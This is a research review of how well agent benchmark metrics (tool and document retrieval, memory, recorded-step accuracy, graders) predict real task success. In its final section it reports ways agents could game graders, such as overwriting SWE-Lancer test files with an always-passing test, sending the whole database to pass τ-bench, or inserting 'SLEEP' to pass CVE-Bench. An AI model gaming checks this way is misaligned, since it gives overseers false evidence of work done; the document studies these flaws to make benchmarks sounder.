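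The relation is probably so tight because the agent could not search again after getting its first list. Partee and colleagues at Arcade, a company whose product lets agents search for tools repeatedly, ran 327 sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 30 office workflows that involved services such as Gmail and Salesforce. The first search found every required tool in 304 sessions (93%), but only 276 sessions passed (84%), so at least 28 of the 51 failed sessions had all the tools from the start. When the agent had a fixed list of all 100 tools, 273 sessions passed, so retrieval was hardly the obstacle. Completeness seems to decide the outcome when tools are often missing, but to predict it much less well when the agent nearly always has them.

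Scores from one collection of tools may not carry over to another either. Partee and colleagues' system had a completeness at 10 of 45% on ToolRet, where it searched 44,453 tools, but 93% when it searched 100.

### Tools missing from the answer key

A retrieval score can also understate how well a retriever works. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, give the example of a request for historical events on a certain date. The benchmark counts only QueryHistoryToday as correct, but four other tools in the collection do the same thing, and a retriever that finds one of them gets no credit.

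One study used language models to measure how often tools other than those listed in the ToolRet benchmark could also fulfill its requests. It covered 7,360 requests. One model split each request into parts that needed one tool each. A retriever proposed 20 candidates for each part, and a second model compared their documentation with that of the accepted tool. A third model then checked that the tools in each combination would work together, since one service can't use another's identifiers. About 68% of the parts had at least one equivalent tool. Requests had an average of 5.3 acceptable combinations of tools, but the benchmark listed only one for each.

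Crediting these combinations raised NDCG@10 for eight general retrievers by 5 to 7 points on average. No score could fall, because the new score takes the best match among the acceptable combinations, which include the original answer. The gaps between retrievers are therefore more informative. Two retrievers with extra training in tool search had led the versions without it by 6.4 and 7.2 points, and those leads shrank to 4.5 and 3.8. The original answer key therefore accounted for 30% and 47% of the apparent benefit of the training. On one category of tools, gte-Qwen2-1.5B had led Qwen3-Embedding-8B by 48.1 to 43.9, but it trailed by 53.9 to 54.7 when the equivalent combinations were credited.

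Step accuracy has the same problem when valid actions are missing from the recording. Shi, Wang and colleagues defend accepting only one answer, arguing that tools with similar descriptions often differ in ways that matter. For a request to find news articles in Chinese, for example, a search tool with a language setting is a better match than one without. That is a fair point, but whether the plainer tool would be good enough depends on what happens when an agent uses it, which can't be determined from an answer key or by a model that reads documentation. Until someone runs the task, a miss on a single-answer benchmark is weak evidence that the retriever would have caused the agent to fail.

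### Finding the documents

Documents are a harder case than tools because the agent has to interpret them correctly as well as find them. In the banking tasks of *τ-Knowledge*, Shi and colleagues measured document recall, the share of the required documents that appeared in the agent's context at any point in the run. The table shows results for agents that searched the documents with command-line tools and for the same models given the required documents at the start.

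| Model | Document recall | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^1 with documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.4% | 24.7% | 9.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.9% | 20.6% | 4.1% | 36.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 10.3% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.6% | 15.7% | 4.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 45.5% | 25.5% | 9.3% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 29.1% | 11.6% | 2.1% | 15.7% |

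GPT-5.2 with high reasoning had the highest success rate on a single attempt, although it retrieved fewer than half of the required documents. Gemini 3 Flash retrieved 62% but succeeded less often, and its pass^4 was less than half of GPT-5.2's.

Shi and colleagues tested each of these six configurations with four search methods. Across the 24 combinations, the correlation between document recall and pass^1, calculated from their published figures, is about 0.52. Excluding the four results for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which did badly on both measures, changes the correlation to about −0.17.

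Document recall predicts task success better when the model stays the same and only the search method changes. For all six configurations, the method with the highest recall also had the highest pass^1. However, recall for command-line search is based on text overlap instead of a count of documents, so it isn't fully comparable with recall for the other three methods. Among those three, the pattern held for four configurations, with one tie and one reversal, and many of the differences were only about a point. Document recall still seems to be a reasonable guide for choosing a search method for a given model, but a poor one for choosing between models.

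Retrieval scores don't measure whether an agent acts in the right order. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, so the agent must handle the increase first. Many agents failed because they handled the requests in the order the customer mentioned them.

Shi and colleagues also measured action recall, the share of expected actions that the agent carried out. If a task calls for three credit card applications and the agent submits one, its action recall is 1/3. The measure does not penalize actions the agent should not have taken, so an agent that submits all three applications and then closes the wrong account would still score 1. Shi and colleagues therefore treat it as an imperfect proxy.

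The large differences between methods appeared in both action recall and pass^1, which were highest when the agents received the documents, followed by command-line search and then the other methods. A smaller difference could appear clearly in only one of them. When a language model filtered one retriever's results for relevance, action recall rose by a statistically significant 5.5 points, while pass^1 rose by 1.1 points, which could easily have been chance. Action recall may have captured real progress that a pass-or-fail grade is too coarse to show, or the extra correct actions may seldom have completed a task.

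*Imagine Before Acting* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak link for "skills", documents that explain how to do a type of job. Agents received the five highest-ranked skills for each of 84 tasks from the SkillUsage benchmark. The paper's improved retrieval method raised recall at 5 from 52.7% to 60.4%. With no other change, GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 48.1% to 49.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 37.1% to 38.5%, gains of little more than one task each.

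Better retrieval may not raise task success, partly because an agent may not open the skills it receives. Even when given exactly the right skills, DeepSeek-V4-Flash opened at least one of them in only 72.6% of its runs. The right skills still helped it a lot, raising its pass rate from 27.5% with no skills to 46.3%. But on a second benchmark, SkillNet-Gym, GPT-5.5 passed 69.5% of tasks without skills and 66.1% with the right ones. The percentages are consistent with 59 tasks, which would make the difference only two tasks, so it may be noise. Still, perfect retrieval didn't visibly help GPT-5.5 there, so a better recall score would have been a poor reason to expect it to pass more tasks.

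### Remembering earlier sessions

An agent that serves the same customer over several weeks also has to retrieve what it learned before. Benchmarks such as LoCoMo test this by asking questions about long earlier conversations. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such questions don't show whether an agent can use what it remembers. Its benchmark has 701 tasks, each a chain of subtasks in separate sessions. In the shopping tasks, an agent makes six purchases, and a television stand, for example, has to fit the television it bought earlier.

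He et al. report that agents with nearly perfect results on LoCoMo do poorly on MemoryArena. The 13 set-ups they tested, which combined various models and memory systems, had average success rates of 9% to 20%. The gap may not be due to memory alone, because MemoryArena includes problems from research papers in mathematics and physics, which an agent with a flawless memory could still fail. The result shows that good recall isn't sufficient, but not whether the memory system with the better LoCoMo score would also be the better choice for MemoryArena.

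MemoryArena's own progress score, the share of subtasks completed, can be compared more directly with success. Again calculated from the published figures, the correlation between the two across the 13 set-ups is about 0.8 for physics and about 0.7 for both mathematics and web search. These correlations overstate how well progress predicts success, because success in these tasks depends on the final subtask, which also counts toward progress. A physics problem has only about four subtasks, so the final one makes up roughly a quarter of the progress score.

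Partial progress poorly predicted how often agents would finish a task. In the shopping tasks, Gemini 3 Flash made 76% of the purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the bundles. If the six purchases in a bundle were independent and equally difficult, it would have completed $0.76^6$, or 19%. In group travel planning, agents satisfied up to 62% of the travelers' constraints, yet the success rate was zero for every set-up. An evaluator could rank these agents by partial progress, but couldn't test whether the ranking predicted success because none of them succeeded.

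*MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four memory systems using the same agent and tasks. In physics, the systems ranked in the same order by progress score and by success rate. In web search, Mem0 had a progress score of 8.9% and answered 3 of 20 final questions correctly, while MemoryLake, the researchers' own product, had a progress score of 6.7% and answered 4 correctly. This reversal depends on a single question, and Mem0 needed a special limit on what it stored to finish the test at all, so it is very weak evidence that choosing a system by its progress score leads to the wrong choice.

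By default, the benchmark's progress score leaves unanswered questions out of the denominator, so an agent can raise its score by skipping questions it would get wrong, without completing any more tasks. One system answered only 65% of the web-search questions and had a progress score of 8.2%. When Zhan and colleagues counted unanswered questions as wrong, its score dropped to 5.6%, which put it behind MemoryLake.

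### Earlier evidence on classification and clustering

Useful evidence on classification and clustering predates current agents and comes from a time when developers built systems from separately trained parts. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested 16 dialogue systems that helped people with tasks such as booking a restaurant. They tested each system with a simulated user and the same 1,000 goals. A conversation succeeded if the system provided all the requested information and a suitable match within 20 turns.

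The first part of such a system classifies what the user wants and picks out details such as the time and place. Here the classifier with the higher component score also had the higher task success. One based on the language model BERT had an F1 of 86.2%, compared with 83.3% for another called MILU. With everything else unchanged, the system completed 80.9% of its conversations with BERT and 77.6% with MILU. That difference of 33 conversations in 1,000 is close to what chance alone could produce.

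Another component, the state tracker, keeps a running record of the user's requirements. Its usual score is the share of turns in which every value in the record is right. Takanobu and colleagues put four trackers into otherwise identical systems.

| State tracker | Turns with every value right | Conversations completed |
|---|---|---|
| COMER | 48.8% | 17.3% |
| TRADE | 48.6% | 22.4% |
| SUMBT | 46.7% | 27.8% |
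| MDBT | 15.6% | 18.8% |

Of the four trackers, the most accurate completed the fewest conversations, and MDBT, with a third of its accuracy, completed slightly more. The system with the BERT classifier, which used simple rules to keep its record, completed far more than any of them, at 80.9%. The paper attributes this larger gap to information the trackers can't represent. For example, they record that the user wants a table at seven, but not that the user is asking to confirm the time, so the next component has to choose a reply without that information. The accuracy score doesn't measure this omission because it covers only what the trackers record. The omission doesn't explain the order of the four trackers' results.

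One example of clustering is log parsing, which groups software log messages that have the same form, such as "order 1001 shipped" and "order 1002 shipped". A fault detector then looks for unusual sequences of messages that may indicate a fault. In *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection*, Khan, Shin and colleagues (2023) combined 13 log parsers with seven fault detectors on three datasets. They scored the parsers in three ways, including grouping accuracy, the share of messages whose group contains exactly the right messages. None of the three scores correlated strongly with how well the detectors found faults.

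The choice of parser can still matter a great deal. In an earlier experiment by Le and Zhang, which Khan and colleagues describe, switching from one parser to another lowered a detector's F1 from 0.755 to 0.609. What mattered, Khan and colleagues found, was distinguishability, meaning that normal and faulty sequences still look different after parsing. If $L_n$ and $L_a$ are the normal and faulty logs, and $\tau(L)$ is the set of sequences that remains after the parser has replaced each message in $L$ with its group, the condition is

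$$\tau(L_n)\cap\tau(L_a)=\emptyset$$

Suppose the shop's log has 10,000 messages, including 30 "refund issued" messages and 20 "refund failed" messages. A parser that puts these 50 in one group and groups the rest correctly has a grouping accuracy of 99.5%, but the detector cannot distinguish failed refunds from successful ones. A second parser, whose only error is splitting the 6,000 "page viewed" messages into two groups, has a grouping accuracy of only 40% but still keeps failed refunds separate from successful ones.

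Fault detection is simpler than customer service, so the result doesn't carry over directly to matching customer records. But it suggests that whether a matching program keeps apart records that call for different actions is a better test than how many pairs it gets right. By that test, the program can merge two of Ana Ruiz's records that differ only in an old phone number, but it should not merge Ana's record with Anna's.

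## Does matching recorded actions predict success on live websites and phones?

Step accuracy, the share of steps where an agent's action matches the recorded one, is the usual component metric for agents that operate websites and phone apps, because testing against a recording requires no working phone, shop account or live website. Suppose a customer in a recording tapped "Orders" to request a refund, but the agent chooses "Help". The step counts as a miss, and the agent still sees the list of orders next, because the screenshots come from the recording.

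In a live run, tapping "Help" opens the help page. The agent may find a refund form there that the customer never used, or go back and try "Orders", or get lost.

Offline tests also differ in what they count as a match. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a family of open models for operating computers. Its test accepts a click anywhere inside a box around the target and typed text that is close enough to the recorded text, but the agent has to stop at exactly the right step. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* gives two scores, one for choosing the right type of action and a stricter one for also getting the details right. On recordings from Chinese phone apps, AgentCPM-GUI-8B chose the right type of action at 82.8% of steps but got the whole action right at 54.3%.

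Self-driving car researchers ran into the same problem earlier. An open-loop test compares a model's steering with what a human driver did in recorded footage. In a closed-loop test, the model steers a real or simulated car and must respond to the situations its steering leads to. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found that two models with the same error on recordings could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Error on recordings correlated much more closely with driving quality when they chose suitable recordings and error measures.

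### When live scores are higher

The strictest offline score counts a task as complete only if the agent matches every recorded action. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* describes this score as a lower bound on true success, since it gives no credit for reaching the same result by another route. (That holds only if the live system still behaves as it did in the recording. An agent that copies a demonstration perfectly can fail on a website that has since changed its layout.)

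The survey cites SeeAct, an agent that used the model GPT-4V to operate websites. Its success rate rose from 12% to 36% when its developers tested it online. The SeeAct paper, *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), attributes the difference largely to the variety of plans that can complete the same task. It also reports 50% success on live websites with "oracle grounding", in which the agent decides what to click and the evaluators make sure the click lands on the right element. The best automatic methods of locating the element still fell 20% to 25% short of oracle grounding. SeeAct's live score therefore depended on both how well it planned and how precisely it clicked.

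Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UItron*, found a smaller rise on popular Chinese phone apps. They recorded 109 tasks with an average of five steps each. The model UI-TARS-1.5-7B matched 77.4% of the steps and matched every step in 29.3% of the tasks, about what independent errors would produce ($0.774^5\approx 0.28$). It completed 38.9% of the tasks on real phones. The researchers' own models also did better live than on the recorded tasks, with the smaller one scoring 44.4% against 40.5% and the larger one 54.1% against 47.4%. However, their live results come from versions with additional training, so only UI-TARS was the same model in both tests.

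Zeng and colleagues attribute the rise to recovery, since a live agent can go back after a wrong tap, whereas a single mismatch fails the whole task offline. But the choice of tasks could explain most of the rise. They ran only 86 of the 109 tasks live because some apps had problems with automatic login. UI-TARS had matched about 32 complete recordings offline. If all 32 were among those 86 tasks, its offline score on them would be 37%, only slightly below its live score. The grading also differed, because GPT-4o judged the live runs and may have been more lenient than exact matching. Recovery plausibly helps, but these results don't show by how much.

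### When good scores flatter an agent

Step accuracy can also make an agent look much more useful than it is. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose an acceptable action at 67.0% of recorded steps. On OSWorld-Verified, a live benchmark of desktop tasks, it completed 4.4% of the tasks within 15 steps. The two results are consistent because errors compound over the course of a task.

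Live scores can also overstate how capable agents are. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 working websites, and used human judges to grade the results. Leading agents did much worse than in their published results on WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark. Many did no better than SeeAct, which was already more than a year old. The exceptions were OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7. The drop shows that a high live score on one set of tasks may not carry over to a broader set with stricter grading. It is not evidence that recordings overstate success, because WebVoyager also uses real websites.

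SeeAct's scaffold was still competitive in October 2025, when the best of 22 runs on Online-Mind2Web in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) combined it with GPT-5 and completed 42.3% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 36.7% with the same scaffold, which cost \$246, and 40.0% with the Browser-Use scaffold, which cost \$1,577. A live score therefore depends on both the model and its scaffold, so a fair comparison with an offline score has to keep both the same.

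### Ranking agents by step accuracy

Step accuracy could still help in choosing between agents if those that match more recorded steps also complete more tasks. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* compares six models' step accuracy, averaged over five collections of recordings, with their success on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of live tasks in Android apps. The middle column gives their scores on a variant of the offline test, which the paper calls semi-online.

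| Model | Steps matched, offline | Steps matched, semi-online | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 56.7% | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 62.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 67.0% |

Offline step accuracy explains about half of the variance in live success ($R^2=0.48$). The prediction is furthest off for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, which matched fewer recorded steps than Qwen2.5-VL-3B but completed four times as many tasks. It also completed more tasks than Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a larger model whose step accuracy was 6 points higher.

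Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it acts, which may lower its offline score. To study the effect, the researchers had each model choose an action 512 times at each of 3,438 recorded steps. Models chose a wider range of actions when they reasoned. Reasoning helped at steps where a model was unreliable without it, but hurt at steps the model had nearly always got right. It lowered scores when models had one attempt per step, but raised them when a step counted as matched if any of eight attempts was right. A live agent doesn't get eight independent attempts at each step, but it can often see that a tap had no effect and try something else. Some of the additional actions may also have been valid but missing from the recording.

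Another problem is that an agent in an offline test reads a history it didn't produce. The history lists the recorded actions and leaves out the agent's own reasoning, which might have included a plan or a note about what to check next. The semi-online test restores some of the agent's own history. If the agent taps "Orders", as the customer did, its action and reasoning go into the history for the next step. If it taps "Help", the evaluator puts in the recorded action instead. The screenshots come from the recording either way, so a wrong tap never has consequences.

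With this change, step accuracy explains 62% of the variance in live success. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, rises from 0.66 to 0.77. That rise comes entirely from the semi-online test ranking Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The paper gives Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking a semi-online score of 57.7% in this comparison but 54.8% in its main results, although the four other models that appear in both have matching scores. With 54.8%, the semi-online test would explain 54% of the variance, and its rank correlation would be no better than that of the ordinary offline test. The paper recommends the semi-online test as an approximation of live runs, not a replacement for them.

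### A closer relation on desktop tasks

Wang and colleagues report a much closer relation between offline and live scores. Their offline test, AgentNetBench, uses 100 recorded tasks on Windows and macOS, and their live test is OSWorld-Verified. Five models have published scores on both.

| Model | Recorded steps matched | Live tasks completed, 15-step limit | Live tasks completed, 100-step limit |
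|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% | 34.8% |

The correlation between step accuracy and live success under the 15-step limit, calculated from these figures, is 0.96. Wang and colleagues describe the relation as a power law, in which live success is proportional to step accuracy raised to some power. From the lowest to the highest model in the table, step accuracy rises by a factor of 1.22 and live success by a factor of 9.9, which corresponds to a power of about 11. An agent that must get eleven steps in a row right, each with probability $p$, succeeds with probability $p^{11}$, which would produce a curve of this kind. But the agents complete several times as many tasks as this formula predicts, so many tasks must be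 shorter or leave some room for error.

The relation may be closer partly because Wang and colleagues had people list several acceptable actions at each step, so an agent can get credit for searching by order number instead of email address. They also argue that offline and live scores should agree when the step limit is low, because an agent has little time to recover from its errors. That is reasonable in principle, but the table gives it little support, since the correlation is hardly lower under the 100-step limit, at 0.95.

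The choice of models probably matters more. Two of the five are general-purpose models that complete almost no tasks, and the other three are specialized agents that complete about a quarter or more. Any score that separates these two groups will correlate strongly with live success. The six models on AndroidWorld are harder to rank because three of them are within about a point of one another in live success.

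Even on the desktop tasks, ranking the specialized agents by step accuracy puts one pair in the wrong order. OpenCUA-7B matched more steps than OpenAI's agent but completed fewer tasks. Under the 15-step limit, the difference in tasks completed could be due to chance, since OpenCUA-7B's success rate varied between 23.1% and 26.2% over three runs. Under the 100-step limit, OpenAI's agent was 4.8 percentage points ahead, and none of OpenCUA-7B's three runs came close to its success rate.

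OpenCUA-7B had an advantage offline because it had trained on demonstrations from the same collection. It stopped at the right moment in only 44.3% of the recorded tasks, compared with 80.0% for OpenAI's agent, but this had little effect on its average score because stopping accounts for only about one in 13 recorded actions. Every task requires the agent to stop, however, and an agent that doesn't recognize that it has submitted the refund request may submit it again.

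### What GUI-Libra adds

Yang and colleagues tested many agents on both recorded Android tasks and live tasks in AndroidWorld. For the 13 single-model agents with both scores, the correlation between step accuracy on the recorded tasks and success on AndroidWorld is 0.87, calculated from the published figures. Step accuracy therefore explains about three quarters of the variance in AndroidWorld success, more than in the six-model comparison and less than on the desktop tasks.

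Yang and colleagues also credited only one action per step, so this result makes it less likely that this scoring rule was the main reason for the weak relation among the six models. But they first repaired their recordings. In AndroidControl, a widely used collection that was also one of the five in the six-model comparison, they found wrong action types or click positions in roughly 20% of the data. An agent that taps the right button gets no credit if the label points to the wrong one. Cleaning the labels improves an offline test and takes much less work than building a live one, although no one has yet isolated how much it improves the prediction of live success.

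The correlation also becomes less reliable when the agents differ in design. A system that combined GPT-5-mini with a separate model for locating screen elements matched 52.8% of the recorded steps and completed 40.9% of the AndroidWorld tasks. GUI-Libra-3B, a small model that Yang and colleagues trained on recordings of this type, matched 57.3% but completed only 25.2%. As with OpenCUA-7B, training on similar demonstrations seems to have raised the offline score more than the agent's ability to finish tasks.

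The live scores are uncertain too. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 30.4% of AndroidWorld tasks alone and 39.1% with an added module that summarized each step. The same model scored 47.6% in the six-model table. The 17-point gap between the lowest and highest of these scores is larger than most differences between models that an evaluator would want to detect, so some of the scatter around any offline prediction comes from the live tests.

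### Limiting drift during training

The comparisons so far are between finished models. Developers also want to know whether an agent that matches more recorded steps after further training has become better at completing tasks.

Training on step accuracy can make an agent less likely to choose other valid actions, so Yang and colleagues penalize it for drifting from its earlier behavior. They first train the agent to imitate demonstrations, then use reinforcement learning to make actions that match the recording more likely. During reinforcement learning, the penalty grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from those it had at the start of that stage, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Many recent training methods omit this penalty because it seems unnecessary for problems such as mathematics, where a checker can recognize any correct answer.

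With the penalty in place, offline and live scores rose together for all four models that they trained.

| Starting model | Recorded steps matched, before and after | AndroidWorld tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36.4% → 57.3% | 3.5% → 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.5% → 59.3% | 7.8% → 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.3% → 62.3% | 27.0% → 42.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% → 64.3% | 30.4% → 42.6% |

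These gains include the effect of imitating demonstrations, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty. As for the penalty's effect, Yang and colleagues conclude from experiments and theory that limiting drift is critical for offline scores to predict live success. The table also shows that offline gains predict live gains only roughly. The 7B and 4B models both gained about 13 points offline, but the 7B model gained 21.8 points live and the 4B model gained 15.6.

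The theoretical argument is weaker than the experimental one. It assumes that the KL divergence from the starting model is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, and it limits the two quantities that can separate step accuracy from live success:

$$\eta\;\le\;\delta+\sqrt{\varepsilon/2} \qquad\qquad C\;\le\;C_{\text{start}}+\frac{H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{\rho}$$

As before, $\eta$ is the probability of a valid action that differs from the recorded one, $C$ measures how far the agent strays from the recorded states, and $H$ is the maximum number of steps. $C_{\text{start}}$ is the value of $C$ for the starting model, $\delta$ is an upper bound on the average probability that this model chooses an action other than the recorded one, and $\rho$ is the frequency of the rarest state in the recordings.

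With realistic numbers, neither limit is very restrictive. If the starting model matches 55% of the recorded steps, $\delta$ is at least 0.45. Even a strict drift limit of $\varepsilon=0.02$ then allows $\eta$ to reach 0.55. For a ten-step task in which the rarest state makes up a thousandth of the recordings, $C$ could increase by $10\times 0.2/0.001=2{,}000$. The formulas show why less drift should help, but developers can't use them to work out how much drift is safe. A developer who trains an agent on step accuracy still has to run some of the intermediate versions live to find out whether task success is rising too.

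## When does a passing grade not mean the task was done?

A live run is only as informative as the grader that decides whether it passed. Graders make two kinds of error: a false pass counts a failed task as a success, and a false fail counts a finished task as a failure. Suppose an agent truly completes a share $p$ of its tasks, and the grader wrongly fails a share $a$ of those and wrongly passes a share $b$ of the rest. The reported score is

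$$S = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

If the shop's agent completes 60 of 100 refunds, and the grader fails 20% of the good ones and passes 10% of the bad ones, the score is 48 + 4 = 52. A better agent that completes 80 refunds scores 64 + 2 = 66, so a real gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. With these error rates, the two errors cancel for an agent that completes a third of its tasks, while the score is too high for weaker agents and too low for stronger ones. As agents improve, false passes matter less because there are fewer failures to pass by mistake, and false fails matter more.

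### How each kind of grader errs

The simplest graders compare text, and a grader that requires an exact match can fail a correct answer over a trivial difference in format. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an update of a benchmark for office work, describes ten tasks in which the agent had to send an email with a given text. The prompt showed each line break as a backslash and an "n", while the answer key contained real line breaks, so an agent that copied the text faithfully failed all ten. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), which corrects a benchmark for building data pipelines, changed its grader to accept "true" for 1, small rounding differences, and rows in a different order. It also dropped 30 of the 2,494 columns that the agents had to produce, because human experts disagreed too often about the right values.

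A more lenient text grader accepts any reply that contains the right answer. If the required text is "\$40", it would accept both "I can't refund your \$40" and a reply that lists every possible amount. Zhu and colleagues, who created the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, found that an agent could pass some *τ-bench* tasks by sending the customer the entire database.

Coding benchmarks usually grade programs by running tests, which can miss errors that the chosen inputs don't trigger. KernelBench asks for programs that run on graphics chips and compares their output with a reference program's on random numbers. One task is to compute the mean of a softmax, which turns $n$ numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The mean is therefore always $1/n$, so a program that returns $1/n$ without reading its input would pass. KernelBench also varied only the numbers, not the data's shape or layout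 in memory. When Zhu and colleagues added tests for such cases, they estimated that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, the agent could score 100% without doing any of the work by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes.

Checking the final state of a database or computer against an answer key avoids most problems of wording, but the key can still be wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from *τ-bench*. In a retail task, the agent is expected to exchange an item for the identical item, although the shop's policy requires a different option. In an airline task, it is expected to grant a \$150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wants to do neither.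 An agent that followed the policy would fail both tasks.

A state check can also go out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's section on the Chrome browser. Kang, in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, describes a grader that still looked for a page element called "search-date" after the website had removed it. The checklist paper estimates that the broken tasks lowered the score of the agent UI-TARS by 28 points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the effect could be that large only if UI-TARS had done all 13 tasks correctly. OSWorld's graders can also score an agent too high, because they check only the part of the system that the task concerns and would miss an unrelated file that the agent deleted.

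A language model can judge free-form answers that no simple rule covers, but it may accept a wrong one. One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. The agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, and the LLM judge accepted it. The judge also accepted empty replies to questions whose correct answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that errors by the judge and by WebArena's text matching inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points. That is far less than in KernelBench, though enough to reorder agents with similar scores. (Judging a whole trace is harder than checking a sum.)

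### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The checklist contains 43 checks. Ten concern task validity, meaning whether success depends on the ability being tested. These include whether the environment is reset between tasks, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether a reference program can solve every task. Twenty concern outcome validity, meaning whether the grader's verdict is right, and which ones apply depends on the type of grader. The other 13 concern reporting, such as whether the developers publish confidence intervals and the score of an agent that does nothing.

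To build their checklist, Zhu and colleagues went through the model announcements of eight leading AI companies from January 2024 to March 2025, along with prize-winning benchmark papers. They found 78 benchmarks and narrowed them to 17 that test agents. They drew the checks from good practice in those benchmarks, published reports of flaws, research on software testing, and their own experience. Then they audited ten benchmarks with open code, giving one point for each check a benchmark met, and ran experiments to measure the effect of the problems they found. The table shows the number of failed checks in their published assessments.

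| Benchmark | What agents do | Task-validity checks failed, of 10 | Outcome-validity checks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fix bugs in software projects | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| SWE-Lancer | do paid freelance programming jobs | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| KernelBench | write programs for graphics chips | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| BIRD | turn questions into database queries | 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Cybench | solve computer security puzzles | 0 | 0 of 2 |
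| MLE-bench | build machine-learning models | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| GAIA | answer questions using tools | 4 | 0 of 2 |
| *τ-bench* | serve customers | 0 | 4 of 8 |
| WebArena | operate websites | 6 | 5 of 10 |
| OSWorld | operate a computer | 2 | 1 of 3 |

Seven benchmarks failed at least one task-validity check, seven failed at least one outcome-validity check, and none met all the reporting criteria. Eight had unacknowledged design weaknesses.

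Those counts treat small and large flaws alike. MLE-bench is among the seven with task-validity problems only because its instructions omit software versions. τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified received perfect marks for task validity, partly because their developers reported that people had checked the answers and tasks. Later audits found wrong answer keys in τ-bench and nearly impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A benchmark that does well on the checklist may still contain many bad tasks, and someone has to inspect the tasks one by one to find out.

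The checklist seems most useful while a benchmark is still under development. CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites, originally detected one type of attack by searching the database's log for a SLEEP command. An agent could pass by putting "SLEEP" anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed the command. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated scores by 32.5 points, and the developers corrected the flaw.

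### An agent that does nothing

In *τ-bench*, some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that stops immediately also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent would pass 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks. In the talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu said that an agent based on GPT-4o scored about 35% on the airline tasks, as did OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

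Repeating the tasks makes the idle agent look even better. It passes the same 19 tasks every time, so its pass^*k* stays at 38% however many attempts the evaluator requires. On the retail tasks, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score fell from 61% on one attempt to under 25% when all eight attempts had to pass.

GPT-4o is still more useful than an agent that does nothing, because it completed some tasks that required a change to the database. But the overall score doesn't show how many. An agent that passes 20 of the 50 airline tasks might have passed all 19 that call for a refusal and one that requires a database change, or 20 that require a change and none that call for a refusal. Separate scores for the two groups would show the difference, although an agent that does nothing would still pass the refusal tasks.

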